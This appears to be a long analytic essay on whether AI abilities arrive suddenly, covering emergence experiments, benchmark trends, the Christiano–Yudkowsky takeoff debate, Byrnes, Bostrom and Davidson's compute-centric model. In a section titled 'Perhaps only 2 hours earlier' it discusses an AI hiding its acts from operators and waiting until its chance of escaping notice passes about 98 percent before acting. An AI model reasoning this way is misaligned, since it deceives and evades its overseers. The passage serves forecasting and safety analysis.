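Most graphs of scores against size show one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. Zhao and colleagues asked what would happen if researchers trained many at each size. Models with the same data and design may differ if their training runs start from different random numbers.

Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random starts at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on luck.

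The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of the model's worst error in each answer, so the models really had learned different things. The ability also had a real minimum size. Models with a single layer were perfect on lengths they had seen but never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. Still, the ability first became possible at a much smaller size than the one at which most models had it.

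To try this on a language model, they took one with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the data, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 could answer in the required format. A model three times as large could do so reliably at 10 percent.

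These results partly support both sides. An individual model may have an ability or lack it, with little in between, while the probability that a new model will have it rises smoothly with size. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't have the ability. How much luck matters for the largest models is less clear, because nobody can afford to train hundreds of them. Zhao and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

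Later work has looked at what happens during training instead of at test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, including word length and the range of vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to explain by a single scoring rule. But a small model's vocabulary is very different from an ability such as understanding a speaker. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

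### Predicting a jump before it happens

Developers could manage sudden jumps if they knew when to expect them, but model size alone is a poor guide. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people preferred to much larger ones. As developers learned how to train models to follow instructions, the size this seemed to require fell by a factor of about fifty.

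Snell and colleagues turned this effect into a method of forecasting. They found that if they fine-tuned a weak model on examples of a task, it began to beat guessing at a higher training loss than it otherwise would, and that more examples moved the starting point further. They described a model's score by a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins and A is the steepness of the rise. They then described how E changes with the number of examples D:

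E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Curves fitted to fine-tuned weak models predict when a stronger model will start to succeed without fine-tuning. The prediction comes from setting the amount of fine-tuning data in the curves to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

They tested the method on four jumps that had already happened, fitting the curves to models with 3 billion parameters and checking the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and school mathematics problems, it predicted the jump using models with at most about a quarter of the training compute needed to reach it (factors of 4.3 and 3.9). It gave less warning on tests of grammatical judgement (2.3) and common sense (1.9). A developer who quadrupled training compute every year would get about a year's warning from the best of these results and less than six months from the worst.

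Meta's Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved fewer than 0.2 percent of the problems in a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to improve at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because Meta would have had to train a larger model on the same data.

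The method shows that a jump can be predictable even when ordinary scores show no sign of it. But someone must first name the ability and collect examples of it. That seems feasible for understanding implied meanings, because people can write down what a speaker meant. It would be harder to collect examples of lies that fooled everyone present. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for jobs that combine many skills. And they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something the weak model already had or helps the model learn something new, so their results can't establish that the ability was there all along.

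Forecasting becomes much easier once models succeed some of the time. Snell and colleagues compare their factor of four with a result from OpenAI, which predicted progress 1,000 times ahead in compute on tasks where models had already started to improve. The first weak successes are therefore worth looking for, even when they are useless in practice.

### Single benchmarks and a composite index

Scores on some recent benchmarks have risen faster than those in the 2022 examples. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5 percent when the set came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had now reached 97.6 percent. The test changed between the two scores, because Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, corrected many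 problems in June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43. The corrections might account for some of the rise, but surely not most of it.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The best score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (revised April 2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The best score therefore rose by more than 60 points in under six months, with at least one intermediate stage. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the same model scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs.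 As with GPT-3's addition, the score depended heavily on how people tested the model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen much more steadily. According to Epoch AI, the best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's separate estimates of the trend since 2024 are 14 and 15 points a year. The index therefore rose at about its usual rate while the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from near zero to nearly perfect.

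These results are compatible because of how people choose benchmarks. A test that models already pass is of little use for comparing them, so researchers publish tests that current models fail. If the problems are about equally hard, steadily improving models will solve hardly any for a while and then most of them within a short period. Researchers then move to a harder test, on which scores again start near zero. Someone who follows only the newest benchmark will repeatedly see abilities that look far off and then suddenly arrive.

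However, the smooth index doesn't show that each ability grows smoothly. Suppose 50 abilities each jump from absent to perfect in a single day, with those days spread evenly over ten years. The average score rises by ten percentage points a year, almost in a straight line, though no ability improved gradually. The index also doesn't indicate which ability will come next, and it leaves out abilities that have no benchmark. It is better evidence against a sudden jump in all abilities at once than against a sudden jump in one.

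METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, are another attempt to track progress without waiting for models to pass a particular test.

### Whether speaker modelling arrived suddenly

On BIG-Bench, tasks that test different parts of speaker modelling showed different patterns of improvement. Wei and colleagues classed the tasks on implicatures and on recognising a speaker's intent as improving smoothly. They classed identifying irony as emergent, with scores jumping at the size of GPT-3 or LaMDA, a Google model of the same period. Scores for understanding metaphors jumped only with PaLM. No model beat chance on a task about presuppositions, which are things a speaker takes for granted.

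Models may learn irony more abruptly than implicature, but it is hard to tell because the tests also differ in format, difficulty and number of questions. Someone who watched only the irony scores would have thought this part of speaker modelling was missing until it appeared in a large model, while the implicature scores showed a weak ability getting better. The smooth results are enough to reject the idea that models had no trace of speaker modelling until just before they became good at it, but some parts of it may still have come suddenly.

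Complete speaker modelling will probably seem to appear suddenly under any test strict enough to settle the forecast. The test proposed earlier would require a model to match human specialists in every field, and separately on jokes, mistakes and lies, which makes 23 requirements if there are 20 fields. If a model has a 90 percent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it has a 9 percent chance of meeting all 23. If the chance for each rises to 99 percent, the chance of meeting them all rises to 79 percent. A forecaster who saw only the final result could conclude that the ability had arrived late and all at once, even if models had been improving at every part of it for years. Researchers who run such a test should publish the 23 scores separately.

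## Arguments that the last abilities arrive in one jump, and the gradualist replies

A sudden jump on one test matters little if other abilities keep improving steadily. Some researchers expect a much bigger jump, in which most of the abilities machines still lack arrive together within months or even hours, producing human-level AI. If they are right, all of these abilities will appear only shortly before the singularity, and a different scoring rule would not have revealed them sooner. Gradualists expect that weaker versions of every important ability will come first and be around long enough for people to use them.

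### The slightly worse machine

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the argument that gradualists most often use. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to work out how to build the thing itself. He reasoned from this roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
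3. People who stand to gain that much will build it and use it as soon as they can.
4. AI will therefore have transformed the world before the incredibly intelligent one exists.

The same reasoning applies to the slightly worse AI, which must have had a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to today's systems. Christiano also argued that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it.

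He also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in recent economic history, since output takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent growth a year.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how a very rapid rise of AI could still pass the test. Suppose AI can replace people at any work, so that world output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and suppose AI's output triples every year. The table also assumes that people's output grows by 3 percent a year and equals 100 in the year when AI's output matches it.

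| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | – |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and doubles again in the year after it, so this counts as slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI produces only about 1 percent of the total when those four years begin. If AI's output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced about an eighth as much as people, and no four-year doubling would have come first. The result therefore depends on how fast AI's output grows, which the point about slightly worse machines doesn't establish.

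Willison (2023) quotes a related remark by Donald Knuth. Novelists had written for decades about life after a singularity, but as far as Knuth knew, none had realised that it would almost surely be preceded by a world in which machines are "0.01% intelligent ..." and millions of people can use them at practically no cost. That world existed by May 2023, when Willison posted the remark, so any singularity will come after such a period. Knuth did not say how long the period would last, and his remark is consistent with five years or a hundred.

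Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records the written debate that followed. In it, Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but argues that an AI could contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later one without having 95 percent of its intelligence, and that 95 percent of the intelligence need not have 95 percent of the effect. He asks which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano's argument holds only if ability rises fairly smoothly as designs improve and effects rise fairly smoothly with ability. Each argument for a jump is an objection to one of these conditions.

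### A missing ingredient

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that today's AI lacks something that would supply many abilities at once:

1. The human brain contains a fairly simple, general method of learning. Its design fits in a small genome, and the same design has learned farming, programming and rocketry.
2. Language models lack this method and make up for it with enormous computing power and a great deal of engineering.
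3. A machine with the method could work out new tasks for itself, so nobody would have to add its abilities one at a time.
4. Once such a machine did anything impressive, it would need very little further research to surpass people at nearly everything.

His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all learn in roughly the same way. There are dozens of theories of how these units work, but none has produced a simulation with practical use today. So there is at least one powerful learning method that nobody yet knows how to build. He also points out that a person operating an unfamiliar robot gets much better within a few hours, without an engineer having to run a research project first.

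Byrnes guesses that the fourth step would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He says *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. Thirty person-years is three years of work for a team of ten. A laboratory with a thousand researchers would need more than eleven days, because they couldn't divide the work perfectly. Byrnes also guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train the AI. If these guesses are right, the jump doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, because people could finish the work on their own before anyone else noticed.

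A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* applied Christiano's argument to the new method, replying that someone will have a weaker version before anyone has the complete one, and may combine it with language models, adding to the existing trend. An early version would probably also waste computing power, so a large laboratory could run it on a big cluster well before anyone could run it on a graphics card. Another reader doubted that the brain's method is simple enough for people to discover all at once.

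Evolution is some evidence for the gradualist view. It works by small changes that each have to be useful, or at least not harmful, so the brain's method probably consists of many parts that were worth having separately. But engineers who copy the brain needn't add the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though steam engines developed gradually.

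Byrnes can accept that weak versions will exist, but he argues that they won't impress anyone, because language models will already do everything the weak versions can. Suppose a new method starts out a hundredth as good as the best language model and doubles in quality every month. It looks useless for more than six months, then catches up, and a month later it is twice as good. The change would look sudden to anyone who watched only the best system, even though tracking the new method would have given half a year's notice. In the 2021 debate, Christiano allowed that a competitor could start out behind and improve faster, but he was betting that people would start using it while it was still slightly worse than what they had.

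The second premise has looked less secure since Byrnes wrote. Scores rose steeply during 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar surroundings. That is much closer to "figuring things out" than a school exam is, but still far from founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, which is Byrnes's example of something language models will never do.

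Even if Byrnes is right about everything, speaker modelling in its everyday form is not one of the late abilities, because language models acquired it without the ingredient he thinks they lack. The abilities that would arrive together are the ones the models haven't acquired, such as running a long project alone or forming concepts no human has had.

### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence that design and ability can come apart is biological:

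1. Chimpanzees have nearly all of what makes up a human brain. He puts it at 95 percent or more.
2. Humans build nuclear plants and spacecraft, and chimpanzees don't do these things even a tenth as well.
3. A small change to a brain can therefore add a very wide range of abilities, including many that evolution never selected for.
4. A small change to an AI could do the same.

Christiano replied that evolution selected for surviving offspring, not for useful chimpanzees, and that the ability to do science came as a by-product. A process of improvement makes gradual progress on whatever it is improving, but other features can change very fast because nothing has been steadily improving them. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise step by step. If general problem-solving helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even if that version is slow,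 expensive or clumsy.

Yudkowsky called this last point "very plausibly true" but denied that it gives people years to spare. Developers who saw a clumsy general system succeed might use a hundred times as much computing power on it, and the system could begin with skills that no early human had, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic. He also thought Christiano had only explained away the awkward example of human evolution. He argued that because natural selection adds few genes at a time, the human case shows that a short step to very broad ability exists, whatever evolution was selecting for.

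The example does show that such a step is possible for brains, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly the abilities themselves would follow. Measured in years, the abilities that separate us from chimpanzees arrived one after another. People with modern brains lived for a very long time before anyone farmed, and their descendants took roughly another 10,000 years to reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky uses the timescale of evolution, on which 10,000 years is almost nothing. From this he forecasts that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month before AI that is great at it. He doesn't show the calculation, but a rough one gives a similar figure. Humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, so 10,000 years is about 1/600 of the time since then, and 1/600 of seventy years of AI research is about six weeks. There is no strong reason to scale the times this way. Human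 culture developed slowly partly because people had to teach every generation from the beginning, and it isn't obvious how much of that delay an AI would share.

### The width of the human range

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people exaggerate the distance between a dull human and a brilliant one because they compare humans mostly with each other. The argument needs three premises:

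1. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, all humans sit close together, since their brains have nearly the same size and design.
2. AI moves along this scale at a fairly steady speed.
3. It will therefore take a long time to reach the dullest humans and very little time to pass the most brilliant.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100, humans fall between 60 and 61, and AI gains a point a year. AI then takes sixty years to reach the human range and one more year to pass through it. Every ability that separates an ordinary person from a great scientist appears within that year.

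The weak premise is that AI advances at a steady speed. An average person's brain is about as big as that of the mathematician John von Neumann, but this measures how similar the two brains are, while a machine has to make up a difference in performance. Nobody knows how to convert one measure into the other. If the last part of the scale is harder to engineer, AI could spend decades within a range that looks narrow anatomically.

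Chess and Go programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of champions, as people found and developed good methods. Once a method is finished, a single program can pass through the human range much faster. AlphaGo Zero, which the laboratory DeepMind trained entirely by having it play against itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best between about the 15th and the 40th hour of a training run. That speed matters more than the years of development to forecasters who think the last abilities need only a finished method.

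Board games have exact rules and allow unlimited practice, so they may understate the time that other abilities take. Speaker modelling is a better comparison. Language models could interpret most everyday requests by 2023, but in 2026 the best models in one test still did worse than people on telephone conversations. Machines have therefore been within the human range on that ability for at least three years. This counts against the idea that machines pass through the range on everything at once, though they could still pass through it quickly on the abilities that remain.

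### Effects that wait for a threshold

Yudkowsky's other argument accepts that ability may grow smoothly:

1. Some effects appear only when an ability passes a certain level.
2. Just below that level the effect is small or absent, even though the ability is nearly complete.
3. Steady progress can therefore produce a sudden change in the world.

His clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built at the University of Chicago. Each generation of neutrons in the pile produces the next, and the multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons per old one. After 10,000 generations, a burst of 1,000 neutrons has practically died out if k is 0.999 but has grown to about 22 million if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky says an almost-working pile did exist "one hour earlier" than the working one.

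He also gives examples from other fields. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just versions of it that flew 80 percent slower. DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 did it well enough to begin replacing other methods. An AI that deceives its operators may behave quite differently once it can hide everything instead of nearly everything.

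The pile is a weaker example of a sudden jump than it seems, because it gives a warning below the threshold. If a source adds one neutron in every generation, the number of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The number doubles each time the distance to the threshold halves, so physicists who count neutrons can see the threshold coming. The power released gives them no warning until very late. How easy a threshold in AI would be to see depends on whether anyone knows what to measure, as the Chicago physicists did from theory.

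Thresholds also differ from user to user, which tends to spread out their effects. A translation that is useless to a court may be good enough for a tourist. The whole world would change suddenly only if many thresholds lay at the same level or one mattered more than all the rest. Yudkowsky thinks one threshold does matter that much, the level at which an AI's improvements to itself lead to still more improvements.

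He also thinks that law and bureaucracy form a threshold. A company might be able to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but this helps little if regulators then take years to allow its sale. In one of his examples, the firm whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips, and that it was unlikely that every country would forbid this. But he conceded that if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started to, a very fast takeoff would be likely.

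Evidence from programming supports both sides a little. MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases. Much of the gain in ability did not reach the final product, but releases still rose rather than staying flat until ability crossed some threshold.

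### "Perhaps only 2 hours earlier"

Yudkowsky's commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, written before his 2021 conversation with Christiano began, shows how much the two sides agree on. He writes that before there is an AI that can hide what it does completely from its programmers, there will be one that can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its acts, "albeit perhaps only 2 hours earlier". Gradualists would also expect the weaker ability to come first, but he included the example to show that a continuous path may be of no use to anyone.

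He adds that the less capable AI would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want its operators to catch it. Suppose being caught would be 50 times as bad for the AI as success would be good. Acting is then worthwhile only if its chance of escaping notice is above 50/51, or about 98 percent. If that chance rises from 95 to 99 percent, the AI's ability has hardly changed, but it goes from doing nothing to acting.

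This requires the AI to judge its own chances well. A system that overestimated its skill at hiding would act too early, and its operators might catch it. Yudkowsky expects such weaker systems to exist, but he thinks people will misread them. When a limited AI learns to avoid what its operators would mark as bad, he expects most operators to be pleased with its behavior. His pessimism is partly about people, so evidence about machines alone can't confirm or refute it.

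The debaters use several intervals between a weaker system and the stronger one that follows it.

| Weaker system | Stronger system | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that hides 95 percent of the meaning of its acts | AI that hides everything | Perhaps 2 hours | Yudkowsky |
| AI that is mediocre at improving itself | AI that is great at it | A month, possibly an hour | Yudkowsky |
| AI that could transform the world, for half the money | AI that could take it over | 6 months | Christiano |
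| AI that could reach vast superiority in a month | AI that could do so in a day | Years | Christiano |

None of these intervals was measured. Yudkowsky qualifies his two hours with "perhaps" and remarks that an hour or a month makes little difference given how people currently prepare. Christiano derives his longer intervals from competition, arguing that someone would already have used the weaker system if it could do practically the same thing. They agree that weaker systems come first but disagree about how long before, and whether anyone would do something useful with them in the meantime.

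This difference matters to a forecaster because an ability whose weak form appears years early can serve as a warning, while one whose weak form appears only two hours early is late for every practical purpose. A gradualist who has shown only that there will be precursors has not yet shown anything about S − t(X), since there would be precursors in both cases.

Yudkowsky wrote that flawless machine translation could plausibly come years before human-level AI. He could imagine a company selling superhuman translation for six months before the end, though he thought this would change nothing important. Someone can therefore believe in a very sudden takeoff and still reject the claim that machines will understand speakers only shortly before it.

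### What earlier technologies can show

A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. If technologies rarely have them, people need a good reason to expect one in AI. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs with massive new capabilities are rather rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. He offers some exceptions that people could have found much earlier: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new baseball bat shape from 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

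These examples answer the objection that somebody would already have found a better kind of AI, since travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades even though the solution was simple. The examples support the rest of his argument less well, because that part requires a discovery that brings hundreds of abilities at once, and a wheeled suitcase does only one thing better. Nuclear fission is the closest to the sudden change he describes, but it gave people only one new source of energy.

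The debaters disagreed about whether AI had already produced a discontinuity. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at Go, as a system that broke the trend with few new ideas. Christiano wanted to plot playing strength against research spending as well as time. Individuals or small groups had written most Go programs before a large laboratory suddenly put a big team on the problem. He thought this explained the jump, which he estimated at a few years of progress, but admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail.

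If Christiano is right, AlphaGo is a poor guide to the last abilities, because several rich companies already spend heavily on general AI and no newcomer could raise the total so abruptly. Yudkowsky answered that heavy spending on a field doesn't fund every approach within it. Armies spent heavily on weapons before anyone tried to build an atomic bomb, and many inventors worked on other forms of transport while the Wright brothers worked on flight. The decisive machine might likewise be an unusual prototype, built with an approach that most of the industry isn't pursuing.

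The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, took a view closer to Christiano's, in which AI has many parts and advances through many separate improvements. The underlying question is how lumpy progress is, meaning how unevenly it is spread over discoveries. If a hundred discoveries together lead to human-level AI and each contributes 1 percent, progress looks gradual, but if one contributes 60 percent, its arrival looks like a jump, even though the other ninety-nine were also useful and came one at a time.

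According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had expected AI to stay specialised, Go programs to improve smoothly and some rival to come close to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had refuted this, because it was a single model that could do many things nobody had specifically trained it to do. GPT-3 did count against specialisation, but a model can be broad and still improve gradually. The steady rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024 suggests that language models have done so. Still, breadth makes it easier for one discovery to raise many abilities together, so if Hanson was wrong about breadth, the gradualist case is weaker.

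Kokotajlo, in work for the research group AI Impacts, searched economic history for violations of Christiano's test, allowing for slower growth in the past. Gross world product doubled in the 300 years after 1300, although it had not doubled over the 1,200 years before. He did not count this as a true violation, because output had already doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and had declined between 1100 and 1300. Part of the later growth may have been recovery. Christiano also suggested that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky raised the similar worry that a rebound from a pandemic could produce such a year without AI.

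This evidence from past inventions shows how often progress on something people already measured broke its trend. It can't show whether there is a threshold that no technology has ever approached, or where it would lie. The history is a reason to put the burden of proof on those who expect a jump and to ask them for a mechanism, but it can't show that a mechanism such as self-improvement would fail.

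### Predictions from the 2021 debate

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted strange things at the end but nothing in particular beforehand, so he could never lose a bet in time for it to matter. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not easily name an early test. Neither five years of stagnation in AI coding assistants nor a massive leap within two years would have surprised him.

Their clearest disagreement was about money. Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computer hardware. He expected this spending to reach trillions before any catastrophe, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because regulation would keep AI from earning so much. Investment has since moved a long way in Christiano's direction. Four technology companies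 planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). But capital spending is mostly for buildings and equipment, so it isn't the quantity Christiano estimated, and neither spending nor revenue has to keep growing until it matches his forecast.

It has also grown at a rate that his view allows. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's position if the world's research spending jumped from a previous record of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. A rise of 77 percent is large but much smaller than that tenfold increase.

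Another of Christiano's forecasts has done worse. He expected competitors to reduce the lead and profit margins of Nvidia, which sells most of the specialised chips for AI. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that sales had more than doubled in a year. Revenue growth doesn't show what happened to margins, and Christiano had allowed that a general boom might lift the company. Still, the result fits Yudkowsky's warning that one firm can stay well ahead even when many rivals have strong reasons to catch up. Christiano's argument is weaker if no other firm has the slightly worse machine.

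## How long the interval could be: time, computing power and automated research

Christiano and Yudkowsky only guessed at the interval between weaker systems and stronger ones. Other forecasters have tried to calculate it from the computing power that the missing abilities require and from how much AI speeds up its own development. Their estimates range from a few months to several decades, partly because they start counting from different events.

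### Ability, effective compute and the calendar

"Close to transformative AI" can mean that machines lack only a few other abilities, that little time remains, or that developers need only a little more effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power doubles effective compute.

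A system that lacks only one important ability might still need a thousand times as much effective compute to acquire it. Developers would need more than four years to achieve that increase if effective compute grew fivefold a year, but only a year and a half if it grew a hundredfold a year.

Lead time is a period on the calendar, and we can work it out from two other quantities:

lead time = number of doublings still needed × time per doubling

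Suppose an ability appears six doublings of effective compute before transformative AI. If each doubling takes four months, the lead time is 24 months. But AI may speed up its own development so much that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The six doublings then take 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 months, or just under 8. The table adds two other cases that also start with a four-month doubling.

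| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for six doublings | Limit for any number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent longer | 39.7 months | none |
| The same | 24 months | none |
| 30 percent shorter | 11.8 months | 13.3 months |
| Half as long | 7.9 months | 8 months |

Effective compute grows 64-fold, or six doublings, in every row. Measured in doublings, the ability appears equally early in all four cases, but the warning time falls from more than three years in the first case to less than eight months in the last.

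### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, estimated how much effective compute separates AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks from AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional. He weighted the tasks by their economic value, and counted a task only if a business could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, or about 13 doublings.

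The gap could be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large, with three times as much data, takes only about ten times the computing power. Businesses also find it hard to automate a fifth of a job, because its tasks depend on each other. Reorganising the work usually takes decades, which businesses wouldn't have in a fast transition. AI that can do part of a job profitably might therefore arrive only a little before AI that can do all of it.

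Davidson also gave reasons to expect a larger gap. AI may be good at some tasks because it can memorise a great deal or practise on huge amounts of data, and these advantages may not help with other tasks. More than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, may have been automated by machines that came nowhere near doing everything. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't account for such differences between tasks, because it puts all abilities on a single scale.

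The length of the crossing also depends on speed. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and could grow a hundredfold. At those rates the crossing takes 5.7 years and two years. He gave two main reasons for fast growth:

- **Investment.** AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. When he wrote, companies were spending roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so they would have had good reason to spend far more.
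- **Automation.** He expected AI to have taken over 20 to 40 percent of the cognitive tasks in AI research by then, which would make that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more. In his simulations, automation made the crossing about 2.5 times shorter.

Assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25 percent chance that the crossing takes less than one year, 50 percent that it takes less than three years and 80 percent that it takes less than ten. He warned that these numbers could easily change. He gave only about a 6 percent chance of a substantial discontinuity near the human range, so most of the fast crossings in his forecast involve rapid but continuous progress.

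If he measured from when AI could do 20 percent of AI research to when it could do all of it, the chance that the interval would last less than three years fell from 50 to 30 percent. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so this interval starts earlier, when AI is giving researchers less help.

Davidson's main estimates are about what AI could do, but transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. He guessed that, if AI does what people intend, businesses would take about ten years to go from using it for 20 percent of economic tasks to using it for more than 95 percent. An ability could therefore arrive only months before human-level AI and still precede transformative AI by several years.

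The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with newer data showing faster growth in computing power and better algorithms. Davidson found that takeoff becomes much faster if human-level AI is easier to train than he assumed. With a training requirement 100,000 times lower, the chance of takeoff in under a year rose from 25 to about 40 percent.

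*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model in which higher economic output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, fully automated software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

### Why the last abilities count most

The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, but AI does 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project goes ten times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth, it goes 100 times as fast. In general, if AI takes over a share f of the work, the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − f).

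Automating the first half of the work can therefore only double the speed, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. This is a reason to expect some abilities to appear shortly before the singularity. The tasks AI researchers still have to do themselves limit the speed of the whole process, and progress may become much faster once machines can do those too. But these abilities needn't be profound, since even getting permission to use a computer cluster would hold up research if only people could do it.

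The limit assumes that automated work can't replace any of the remaining human work. Davidson's estimates of 1.3 and 1.8 are slightly above the limits of 1.25 and 1.67 for 20 and 40 percent automation. That is possible if, for example, a team that can't tell which experiment is most promising has AI run all of them.

Thomas Kwa built a forecast on this limit for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve. Each step in the table requires effective compute to grow by the same factor, which Kwa guesses is between 4.5 and 67.

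| Steps after AI can do half the work | Share automated | Limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 |
| 4 | 98% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 149 |

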